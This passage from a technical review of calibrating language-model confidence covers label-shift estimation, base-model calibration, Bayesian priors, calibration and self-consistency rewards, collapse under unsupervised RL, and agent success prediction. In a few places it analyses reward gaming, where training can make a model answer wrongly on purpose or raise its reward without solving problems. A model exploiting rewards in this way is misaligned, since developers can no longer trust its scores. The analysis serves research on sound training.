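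where h is the share of new answers marked "high", and t and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers marked "high" on the old, labelled set. In the example, this is (0.529 − 0.368) / (0.903 − 0.368) = 0.30. Signal B gives the same estimate because the method uses only the groups, not the probabilities assigned to them.

The signal has to rank answers because a small denominator magnifies any error in h. With 1,000 new answers, the margin of error in h is about 3 points. Dividing by 0.535 gives a margin of about 6 points of accuracy, even if t and f are known exactly. If a weaker signal marked 75% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones "high", the margin would be about 29 points. Signal C marks correct and wrong answers "high" equally often, so the denominator is zero and there is no estimate.

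Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, instead use the probabilities:

1. Start with the old base rate.
2. Correct every new probability with the prior-odds formula.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example, the estimate goes from 62% to 52%, 45%, 41% and 38%, and eventually settles at 30%. The procedure is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which searches for the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely. With Signal C, every corrected probability equals the assumed base rate, so the estimate stays at its starting value.

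Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on data with equal numbers of two classes, then tested them on data with other proportions. The table gives the estimated share of one class.

| Test data | True share | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Artificial | 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Artificial | 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% |
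| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

EM was closer in most of these tests. For diabetes, correcting the outputs with its estimate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, while using the true share raised it to 78.3%. But the researchers created the new proportions by selecting cases according to their class, which guaranteed label shift. There is no such guarantee when a language model is given a set of harder questions.

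EM also requires calibrated probabilities. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found that temperature scaling often left the average prediction too high or too low for some classes. They got better results by adding an adjustable constant for each class, which with two classes amounts to Platt scaling. They also recommend using the average calibrated score on the old data as the old base rate, instead of the share of positive labels. If the scores average 68% but 62% of answers are correct, entering 62% as the old base rate means EM will estimate a rise in accuracy even on unchanged data.

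Both methods need earlier labels, either to fill in the confusion matrix or to calibrate the scores. Neither can distinguish the strong case from the weak one, and each would estimate 62% accuracy in both cases.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial test of the label-shift assumption, which is to reweight the old labelled examples to match the estimated base rate and then check whether their features resemble those of the new examples. If the only feature is a score of "high" or "low", some base rate will usually fit perfectly, so the test needs finer scores or other features, such as answer length. Passing the test does not prove the assumption, because a change in correctness may leave all these features the same.

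### Borrowing the level from a base model

A base model can supply a level for each answer instead of one average for the whole set. Base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions, so *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to evaluate the post-trained model's answers. The method has two forms.

In the direct form, *BaseCal-ReEval*, the post-trained model answers the question, and the base model then reads the question and answer. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens:

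c = (1/T) Σ P_base(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Suppose the post-trained model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98, while the base model gives them 0.90, 0.50 and 0.80. Using the base model's probabilities lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.73.

The cheaper form, *BaseCal-Proj*, avoids running the base model on every answer. During training, both models read the same questions and answers, and a linear map learns to turn the post-trained model's final hidden state h into the base model's:

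φ(h) = Wh + b.

Training minimises the squared distance between φ(h) and the base model's actual state. It used up to 10,000 questions per dataset, without their correct answers. At inference, the base model's output layer converts φ(h) into token probabilities, so the only extra computation is applying φ and that layer.

The table shows the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| | Own token probabilities | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature scaling with labels |
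|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, the borrowed level is almost as good as one set with labels. On the other three datasets, BaseCal removes about half the error but leaves far more than setting the level with labels does. The gap on Natural Questions also appears in models other than Llama, with BaseCal-ReEval leaving an ECE of 0.316 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.230 for Olmo2-7B.

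### Why the borrowed level fits some datasets better

Tan and colleagues do not explain the poor result on Natural Questions, but the linear map cannot be the cause, because the base model does no better in their results.

Averaging token probabilities is one likely cause. The theory by Nakkiran and colleagues predicts that the share of a base model's samples with the most common meaning will be calibrated. It doesn't predict this for the average probability of the tokens in another model's answer. In a name of three tokens, the base model might give the first a probability of 0.30 and the others 0.95 each, because the rest of the name is easy to guess. The average is 0.73, although the probability of the whole name is only 0.27. This inflation is smaller on easy questions, where the first token is also likely. The model that Xi and colleagues tested did worse on NQ-Open, a version of Natural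 Questions, than on TriviaQA, so Natural Questions is probably the harder dataset.

The base model may also be less well calibrated on these questions. Tan and colleagues based their method on base models being well calibrated on TriviaQA, where BaseCal also works well. SQuAD has a further problem because people wrote its questions about specific passages, which the prompt did not include. One could separate these explanations by sampling answers from the base model and measuring what share have the same meaning as the post-trained model's answer. If that share were calibrated on Natural Questions, averaging over tokens would be the likely cause.

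A different problem arises when a method uses the base model's confidence in its own answer. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits a temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities close to a base model's. When the two models choose different options, the base model's confidence describes its own choice, which is usually less accurate. Including these questions made the post-trained model underconfident, so the paper fits the temperature only on questions where both models agree. This problem does not explain BaseCal's gap, because BaseCal scores the post-trained model's answer and the remaining error is probably overconfidence.

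The method by Luo and colleagues can also use a base model unrelated to the model being corrected. On medical multiple-choice questions, using any of three small base models from other developers reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. The base model with the lowest ECE of its own gave the best result.

BaseCal's level is stable between datasets but not necessarily accurate. For Llama, training the linear map on one set of questions and testing it on another changed ECE by less than 0.001 on average, while transferring a fitted temperature between datasets raised ECE by 0.089. These figures still imply that the transferred temperature had the lower average ECE on the four question-answering datasets, about 0.15 to 0.18 compared with BaseCal's 0.20. At least for this model, using labels from a different dataset was therefore slightly better than using none.

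### Difficulty, past frequencies and market prices

Other priors can also give each question its own level. If people or earlier models have attempted the same questions, their success rates indicate difficulty. If difficulty d is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each answer is right with probability 1 − d, a forecaster who knows only d can state 1 − d and get an ECE of zero, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar simulation. Like the difficulty-based signals described earlier, such a prior cannot help choose between two answers to one question. Combining it with a signal that already reflects difficulty also causes the double counting described above.

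Past frequencies serve the same purpose in forecasting. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that prompts a model to predict whether company mergers will go through by starting from historical completion rates and then adjusting for evidence about the particular deal. Prompting does not guarantee that the model will weigh the two as Bayes' rule requires. The base rate is also hard to beat. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly did worse than the base rate.

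A market price is a more specific prior because traders have already taken account of news about the event. The *AIA Forecaster* (2025) report tested whether combining prices with a language model's forecasts improved on either alone. It fitted

p = w × model forecast + (1 − w) × market price,

with w between 0 and 1. On heavily traded markets, where the price beat the model, w was about one third and the mixture beat both. With a forecast of 0.60 and a price of 0.90, for example, the mixture would be 0.80. On ForecastBench, where the model beat the market, the price added nothing. How much to trust a price therefore depends on the market, and finding the right weight takes resolved questions.

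A model that is shown the market price may still use it badly. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) notes that a model can overreact to weak evidence even when the prompt presents the price as a prior, so the paper also mixes the model's forecast with the price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found the opposite tendency on events that did happen. Models that could see market data rarely gave probabilities as extreme as the market's, even when the market price implied near certainty.

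### Combining a prior with a few outcomes

A few labels can correct an imperfect prior, and a prior can steady an estimate from few labels. The standard way to combine them is to describe the prior for the accuracy as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Its mean is a/(a + b), and it carries about as much weight as a + b labelled answers. After k correct answers among n random ones, the updated distribution is

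Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

Suppose that comparable models average 30% on the new questions, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models. For a mean m and standard deviation s,

a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1 = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20,

so the prior is Beta(6, 14). This treats the new model as another draw from the same group, which would be wrong if it were much stronger than the rest.

Someone then labels 20 random answers and finds 9 correct. The updated distribution is Beta(15, 25), and its mean of 37.5% falls between the prior's 30% and the labels' 45%. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points, compared with 22 for the labels alone. Using 37.5% in the prior-odds formula changes Signal A's values from 0.80 to 0.60 and from 0.20 to 0.08. With 200 labels and the same share correct, the prior would hardly matter, because the estimate would be 43.6%, close to the labels' 45%.

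The strength of the prior matters as much as its mean. In an example from *LLM-Prior* (2025), a language model turned verbal descriptions of a coin into beta distributions, and the researchers updated each one with eight heads and two tails.

| Belief about the coin | Prior | After 8 heads and 2 tails | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 |
| Quite confident that it is fair | Beta(5, 5) | Beta(13, 7) | 0.65 |
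| Very certain that it favours heads | Beta(18, 2) | Beta(26, 4) | 0.87 |

In the accuracy example, Beta(60, 140) also has a mean of 30%, but the same 20 labels would move that mean only to 31.4%. A prior that strong is justified only if comparable models differ in accuracy by about 3 points.

The benefit of a prior from related data can be modest. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) estimates how well language models perform as judges, using 10 samples from a new dataset and a prior based on similar datasets. The prior reduced the average margin of error by 5% to 25%. For a simple accuracy estimate, reducing the margin by 25% without a prior would take about 78% more labels, or only about eight more when there are 10.

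### Testing whether a prior deserves trust

A small random sample can reveal a bad prior. Before the update, the prior predicts that the number of correct answers will have a mean of nm and a standard deviation of

√( n m(1 − m)(a + b + n) / (a + b + 1) ).

For Beta(6, 14) and 20 labels, this gives an expected 6 correct answers with a standard deviation of 2.8. Finding 9 would be unremarkable, but 15 would be more than three standard deviations above the mean. In that case, the user should drop the prior or weaken it considerably instead of averaging it with the labels.

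Past datasets with known outcomes provide a stronger test. For each dataset, one sets the prior by the procedure used in practice, without looking at that dataset's outcomes, and then uses the outcomes to compare the Brier scores of the corrected and original probabilities. The true accuracy should fall inside the prior's 95% interval on about 95% of the datasets. If it falls outside more often, a + b is too large. The test also detects a change in the likelihood ratio when the base rate is right, because the correction then improves the Brier score less than expected or makes it worse.

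## Training confidence against outcomes or against itself

Recalibration maps and priors correct a model's confidence after training. A developer who can still train the model can instead make confidence part of the reward. The reward can compare confidence with checked outcomes, or it can treat the model's own confidence as evidence that an answer is right. The second approach requires no checked outcomes.

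### What a reward for correctness leaves open

If a model gives an answer with a stated confidence q and the reward is only the outcome Y, its average reward is p, the probability that the answer is right, whatever q is. A model that always states 0.99 gets the same average reward as one that states p. Training therefore doesn't favor any value of q, but it does push the probabilities of the answers themselves towards 0 and 1, as described earlier.

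Damani and colleagues (2025) address this with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = Y − (q − Y)².

The first section showed that the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, this is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right. In the earlier example, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%:

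| Answer and stated confidence | Expected reward, correctness only | Expected reward, with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A, stated at 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| A, stated at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| B, stated at 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

If the penalty is too heavy, the model can score higher by being wrong on purpose. With a weight of 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns at best 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. This penalty doesn't cause the problem at a weight of 1 or less, but the logarithmic score causes it at any weight, because its expected penalty exceeds the expected reward when p, the chance of being right, is small enough. With a weight of 1, a deliberate error scores higher than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65.

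Even with the Brier penalty, the best policy always answers A. Ten sampled answers would all agree, although A is right only 60% of the time. The reward corrects the model's stated confidence, but agreement among samples still overstates accuracy as much as before.

### Rewarding agreement in meaning

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) train agreement among a model's answers instead of its stated confidence. They had found that a Llama model trained with RLCR stated different confidences in responses that gave the same answer, so the number depended partly on wording. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), samples eight answers to each training question. A right answer earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to the share of the other seven that agree with it. A wrong answer earns only a bonus, proportional to the share that disagree with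 it.

Suppose three of the eight answers are right and five are wrong. Each right answer gets a bonus of 2/7, or 0.29. Each wrong answer gets 3/7, or 0.43, if all five are identical, and 1 if they all differ. A reward for correctness alone would give the wrong answers zero in both cases, so it would not discourage the model from settling on one wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues prove that the bonus alone does not directly reward switching from a wrong answer to a right one, so they start with a small weight and increase it during training. But in this example, a final weight above 1.4 would give scattered wrong answers a higher total than right ones.

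The bonus equals 1 − |Y − a|, where a is the share of agreement. As the first section showed, this plain distance is not a proper score. If the model can only answer A or B, the expected bonus equals the expected reward for correctness, so it is highest when the model always answers A. The bonus therefore does not guarantee the right level of confidence. Neither does the confidence the researchers compute, exp(−semantic entropy), which is 0.45 for the earlier example where seven of ten samples mean Paris. Only a test can show whether such answers are right 45% of the time.

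They trained three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested them on new HotpotQA questions and on three other datasets: TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open. The table averages the results over the three models. Rewarding Doubt is another method that trains stated confidence on outcomes.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar data | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, unfamiliar data |
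|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 0.285 | 0.186 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Correctness reward only | 29% | 0.270 | 0.198 | 0.813 | 0.750 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 25% | 0.146 | 0.153 | 0.854 | 0.755 |
| RLCR | 27% | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.706 | 0.689 |
| CSR | 27% | 0.103 | 0.121 | 0.903 | 0.813 |

CSR and the correctness reward give the cleanest comparison, because both rows measure agreement among samples and only the bonus differs. CSR cut ECE by more than half on familiar questions and by about 40% on unfamiliar ones, but accuracy on HotpotQA was two points lower. The improvement was uneven, and Mistral still had an ECE of 0.25 on MS MARCO.

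The comparison with RLCR is less even. The RLCR results come from the developers of a rival method, who ran RLCR themselves, not from Damani and colleagues. CSR also needs several answers to every question to produce its confidence, while RLCR and Rewarding Doubt use a single stated number. Still, RLCR's expected reward is highest when ECE is zero, and an ECE of 0.21 on questions from the training dataset is far from zero. Either the training stopped short of the best policy or what the model learned did not carry over to new questions.

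### Whether right-or-wrong labels can teach a probability

Nair and Sinaga (2025) offer a more drastic explanation in *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision*. They claim to prove that no neural network can learn confidence that is both well calibrated and varied from labels that record only whether an answer was right or wrong. A right answer gets the same label whether it had a 60% or a 90% chance of being right. Each label carries at most one bit of information, but distinguishing eight equally common confidence levels takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. They call the missing two bits irrecoverable.

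This counts the information in one label, but training uses thousands of labels. Among 100 answers at each of the two levels, about 60 will be right at one level and about 90 at the other, a difference that is easy to detect.

The second part of the argument concerns how training changes the confidence c. For a right answer, squared error pulls c towards 1 with a force proportional to c − 1, whatever the true probability was. Nair and Sinaga conclude that all right answers must end up with the same confidence. However, a model that is right 60% of the time on some kind of question is wrong the other 40%, and those answers pull c towards 0. The average pull is

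p(c − 1) + (1 − p)c = c − p,

which vanishes at c = p. The paper itself contains a lemma showing that the true probability minimises expected squared error. The theorem that follows says that confidence collapses anyway, but its proof relies on the step that leaves out the wrong answers.

They also report that every training method they tried failed on three sets of images. One of these methods charged λ₁(1 − c)² for a right answer and a heavier λ₂c² for a wrong one. That penalty is lowest at

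c = λ₁p / (λ₁p + λ₂(1 − p)),

so if λ₂ is three times λ₁, a model with a true probability of 0.80 does best by stating 0.57. Underconfidence is what this penalty rewards. In any case, failed training runs can't prove that something is impossible, and one success is enough to refute the claim. The probe by Xi and colleagues, which learned from outcomes and stayed calibrated on two datasets with very different accuracies, is one such success.

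Part of the objection still holds when data is finite. Estimating an accuracy near 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 labels. A model that has to learn separate values for eight kinds of question would need about 3,000, and it can only learn values for kinds it can tell apart. A network that sees the same questions many times with the same labels can also memorise them, reducing its squared error to zero by outputting 1 or 0 for each. Its confidence on new questions may then be extreme as well.

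RLCR is also hard to optimise because its average reward is nearly flat around the maximum. Stating 0.70 when the true probability is 0.60 lowers the average reward by only 0.01, but the reward for a single answer stated at 0.70 is 0.91 if the answer is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. Such small differences in the average are hard to detect when individual rewards vary this much, which may be one reason why RLCR ended far from an ECE of zero in the tests above.

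### Training the order of confidence instead

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) raise a milder objection in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a label of 0 or 1 is not a calibrated probability, so training should not pull confidence towards it. They prefer relative targets, which only require some answers to get higher confidence than others.

Their method trains models that read images as well as text. The model samples eight answers to a question and states a confidence for each. For every pair of a right answer i and a wrong answer j, the ranking loss is

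max(0, 0.05 − (cᵢ − cⱼ)),

which is zero once the right answer's confidence is at least 0.05 higher. A second loss compares an ordinary image with a degraded copy, such as a blurred one. It penalises the model unless its confidence is lower on the copy, by a margin that can grow with the damage.

The premise is correct but does not support the conclusion. Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average of the labels, and that average is the probability, so no single label has to equal it.

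Relative targets also can't set the overall level of confidence. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.90 satisfy the ranking loss as well as 0.15 and 0.10 do. When all eight answers are wrong, there is no correct answer to compare them with, so the loss provides no training signal on the hardest questions, where overconfidence tends to be worst. The loss for degraded images does lower confidence where accuracy is likely to fall, but its margin depends on the developer's settings, not on how much accuracy falls.

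Cui and colleagues nevertheless report that the two losses together gave the best calibration on all three models they tested, and that the ranking loss raised accuracy. Better calibration is plausible when a model starts out overconfident and training mostly lowers its confidence on degraded images. The ranking loss also addresses a weakness of several well-calibrated signals described earlier, which could barely distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A developer could combine it with a Brier penalty, which would set the level of confidence.

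### Using the model's own opinion as the reward

Outcomes are hard to obtain, so many researchers have tried rewards computed from the model's own outputs. Some methods reward answers with high token probabilities or low entropy. Others sample several answers to the same question, treat the most common one as correct, and give a reward of 1 to every sample that matches it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*

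They start from a standard form of reinforcement learning in which β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training with a majority reward ran to its optimum, it would change the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β).

With β = 1, an answer that the model gives 40% of the time would rise to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three such rounds. Real training steps move only part of the way, but He et al. prove that the probability still approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every step makes some progress. They checked this on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer's share started between 7% and 15% and reached at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

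The formula does not include the correct answer. If the most common answer is right but makes up only 40% of the samples, sharpening raises the chance that a single sampled answer is right from 40% to nearly 100%. If the most common answer is wrong, sharpening lowers the right answer's chance to nearly zero.

Either way, the training damages confidence. Suppose that agreement among samples is calibrated at first and that the majority answer is right on 62% of questions. If training fully sharpens the model without changing any majority answer, agreement will be 100% on every question. ECE will then be 0.38, the difference between 100% agreement and 62% accuracy. AUROC will be 0.5, because agreement will no longer differ between safe answers and doubtful ones.

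He and colleagues tested whether such training corrects errors by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems one at a time and rewarding answers for their average log probability. On 22 of the 25, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Early gains, then collapse

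The researchers then trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems using a majority reward. On separate competition problems, it at first matched and sometimes beat a copy trained with the true answers. Its accuracy then fell while the majority reward kept rising.

In one such run, *reward accuracy*, the share of individual rewards that match what an answer key would have given, fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in training rewards (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). Gupta and Joshi credit the run to He and colleagues, whose text describes this pattern but does not state the two values, so they probably come from a plotted training curve. The run's length is consistent with He and colleagues' standard set-up, in which one pass through 17,000 problems at 64 per step takes about 266 steps.

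Reward accuracy would fall somewhat even if no majority answer changed. Suppose that three of eight samples give the same wrong answer and the other five are wrong in different ways. The majority label is wrong, but five of the eight rewards are right because those five samples correctly earn zero. If all eight samples later give the same wrong majority answer, every reward is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier study in which, at the start of training, only 37% of majority labels were right but 92% of rewards were right.

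The fall in accuracy on separate problems is clearer evidence of harm. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the majority answers became less accurate before performance collapsed. The theorem does not predict this because it assumes that the majority answer stays fixed. In practice, the model uses the same weights for every question, so making it more confident in a wrong answer to one can change its answers to others. When Wang and colleagues removed the wrong majority labels from training, performance stayed stable, which suggests that those labels were the main cause.

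Careful tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. He et al. varied four training settings for five internal rewards, and performance eventually fell with nearly every combination. With the most stable settings, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. How the model collapsed depended on the reward. Rewards that multiply token probabilities favour short answers, so the model's answers shrank. Rewards that average entropy over tokens favour predictable text, so the model repeated itself. In both cases the reward rose, but the model did not solve more problems.

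### Where internal rewards help

Internal rewards can help when the set of training problems is small. In an experiment with 600 training steps for every set size, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Runs with different random seeds gave the same result. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After training on 32 problems, the model's output distribution had moved about half as far from its starting point as after training on 512.

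This suits *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the very questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. Training on the 40 problems of one mathematics competition improved accuracy on them and on a second competition. In another test, two models trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for school students:

| | Majority of 1,024 answers, before training | Average single answer, after training |
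|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

If training had only made each model give its original majority answers more often, the second column could not exceed the first. The models must therefore have changed some answers from wrong to right.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Gupta and Joshi report that the original study of this method reached only 40.2% with the larger model. They also warn that these models may have already seen AIME 2024 problems, which could make almost any training look useful. On another benchmark, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on true answers. The gain from random rewards mostly did not appear in other model families.

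A gain in accuracy does not show that the model's confidence was right. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong. The model became certain of those wrong answers, yet its scores on two competitions improved. Sharpening may have helped on other problems where the model's confidence did match correctness. Earlier work they cite attributes some early gains to the model learning the expected answer format.

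Internal rewards may also help developers choose a model for ordinary training with an answer key. Across seven models, the longer a model trained on a majority reward before its reward accuracy fell below 1%, the more it tended to gain from ordinary training. This test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary training. He et al. say the test needs no true answers, but their definition of reward accuracy requires them.

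Rewarding a model for answers it judges correct can work better than rewarding its confidence, if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In number puzzles where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, checking a solution takes a little arithmetic. When the model was rewarded for solutions it judged correct, reward accuracy dipped around step 200 but recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned model went from solving just above 60% of puzzles to over 80%. The version without instruction tuning succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt.

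### How much outside checking prevents collapse

For harder tasks, a limited supply of real outcomes can keep training on course. Wang and colleagues allowed themselves true answers for 20% of the training problems, which is about 3,400 in a collection of 17,000. Their method, CARE, chooses them during training:

1. A small classifier reads the model's hidden states, the lengths of its answers and how far they disagree. It estimates whether the majority answer is right.
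2. The problems with the most reliable majority answers keep them as labels, with less weight where the classifier is less sure.
3. Among the other problems, a second classifier predicts where the true answer would change the training signal most. The method buys labels for these.
4. The method leaves out the remaining problems.

The third step favours problems where a minority of samples are right. Suppose five of eight samples share a wrong answer and the other three are right. With the majority label, GRPO would reinforce the five and suppress the three, and the true label exactly reverses this. If all eight samples are wrong, the true label gives them all zero reward, which removes a harmful signal but gives the model nothing new to learn from.

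| Average score on six mathematics tests | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for a random 20%, majority labels for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True labels where they change the signal most, majority labels for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, true labels for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
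| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling randomly chosen examples hardly helped. CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between majority labels and full labelling. Good selection is only part of the reason. The method in the fourth row uses the true answers to pick the most valuable labels, which no real system could do, and CARE still beat it. The main difference is that CARE discards doubtful majority labels instead of training on them. In a separate test, methods with random or other simple selection also improved when the researchers left out all the majority labels.

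A formal proof check can replace purchased labels in subjects where answers can be formally proved. Gupta and Joshi's method, JURY-RL, takes the majority answer among a model's samples and uses Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check a proof of it. Only one answer per problem needs checking. One model averaged 35.40 on nine tests when trained with this check and 35.56 when trained with an answer key, and the results for two other models were similar. The weak point is the translation of the problem into formal language, because Lean can't check that the translation matches the original problem. About 15% of the answers that this system accepted were wrong.

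Even a poor checker can help if training doesn't rely on it too heavily. In another study in the survey, only 25% to 39% of the answers a checking tool approved were right. Giving approved answers extra weight in a majority vote still beat an unweighted one in all 15 combinations of model and test, but discarding the answers the tool rejected made results worse.

Occasional checks are not always enough. Gupta and Joshi also tested rewards with a flaw that the model could learn to exploit, such as a bonus for using a particular word. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step turned some permanent stalls into delays, but preventing complete collapse required one on every second step.

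These experiments on outside checks measured how many problems the models solved, not whether their confidence was calibrated. Even a stable run can push agreement towards 100%, so anyone using the trained model's confidence as a probability must first recalibrate it on new outcomes.

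## Estimating success in multi-step tasks with feedback and world models

An *agent* is a model that works on a task in many steps. It chooses an action, such as a shell command or a movement of a robot arm, sees the result and chooses again. The outcome Y is now 1 if the whole task succeeds. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, gives the target for the confidence at step t as

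cₜ = P(Y = 1 | hₜ),

where hₜ is the history so far, meaning the instruction and all earlier actions and results. This probability should change as results come in, but its average over a set of tasks should not. If an agent's forecasts average 0.8 at the first step and 0.4 at the tenth on the same tasks, at least one average is wrong, because both forecast the same outcomes.

### Why step confidences do not multiply

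Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step gives its chance of success only if every step has to be right and each confidence is the chance that the step is right given that all the earlier ones were. Under those conditions, an agent that is 95% sure of each of ten steps has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of success.

Agents can often recover from mistakes. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and repairs four out of five mistakes, each step ends well 99% of the time, and the chance of success is 90%. Steps also share causes, so their outcomes are not independent. Suppose that, without repairs, each step is right 99% of the time on half of the tasks and 91% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the agent succeeds on (0.904 + 0.389)/2 = 65% of tasks, compared with 60% if the steps were independent. Small errors in stated confidence also compound. An agent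 that states 0.99 when 0.95 is right overstates its chance of success by 4 points at each step and by 31 points over ten steps.

Hathidara raises a more basic problem. Many tasks have several valid routes, so "the right step" has no clear definition. An agent looking for a cup may search the kitchen or the bedroom first. The method therefore labels every step with the final outcome of the attempt.

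### Probes on coding agents

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested whether hidden states can predict if a coding agent's attempt will succeed. Three open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters worked on 200 tasks in a Linux shell, 1,014 database queries and 971 Python problems, with up to ten turns per task. The main probe takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each action, averages these states over the attempt and reduces the result to 64 numbers for a logistic regression. A second method uses 28 features that describe how far the hidden states move between steps. The baselines use only token probabilities, either their average or 48 features that describe how they change during the attempt.

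The action probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations of model and environment. The exception was DeepSeek-Coder on shell tasks, where the second method scored 0.73 and the probe 0.65, but that model solved only about 45 of the 200 tasks. These are its results on Python, where it solved 35.6%:

| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.520 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
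| 48 token-probability features | 0.645 | 0.038 | 0.218 |
| Movement of hidden states | 0.670 | 0.037 | 0.211 |
| Action probe | 0.784 | 0.040 | 0.179 |

The first signal is a real example of Signal C. A constant forecast of 35.6% would have a Brier score of 0.229. Fitting the average token probability to outcomes set it at the right level, but it could barely distinguish successes from failures. This signal had the lowest ECE in four of the nine combinations but never had the highest AUROC.

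The probe averages over all the actions in an attempt, so these scores apply to finished attempts and don't show how early the probe could have predicted a failure. Each model made only one attempt per task, so the probe may partly be recognising hard tasks.

### Separating foresight from difficulty and step number

Hathidara's experiments address both of these problems. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, stated a probability of success at every step, and a Brier reward scored it against the final outcome. Training used groups of attempts at the same task, which GRPO samples anyway.

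In such data, a score that only counts steps can appear to predict success. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 5 steps and another fails after 50. If the score falls by one at each step, a random step from the success outscores a random step from the failure 95% of the time, because most of the failure's steps come later than any step of the success. On recorded attempts in three environments, a predictor that used only step number and output length had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, compared with 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 for the trained confidence.

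Hathidara therefore reports three versions of AUROC (pooled, between tasks and within tasks), similar to the split described earlier for questions. A fourth, depth-matched version compares attempts at the same task only at the same step number, so it measures only how well the outcome of an attempt is predicted.

Restricting the first three comparisons to the first few steps also reduces a step counter's AUROC to about 0.5. The table shows results for ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The ranges cover four versions of the reward, with one training run each.

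| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
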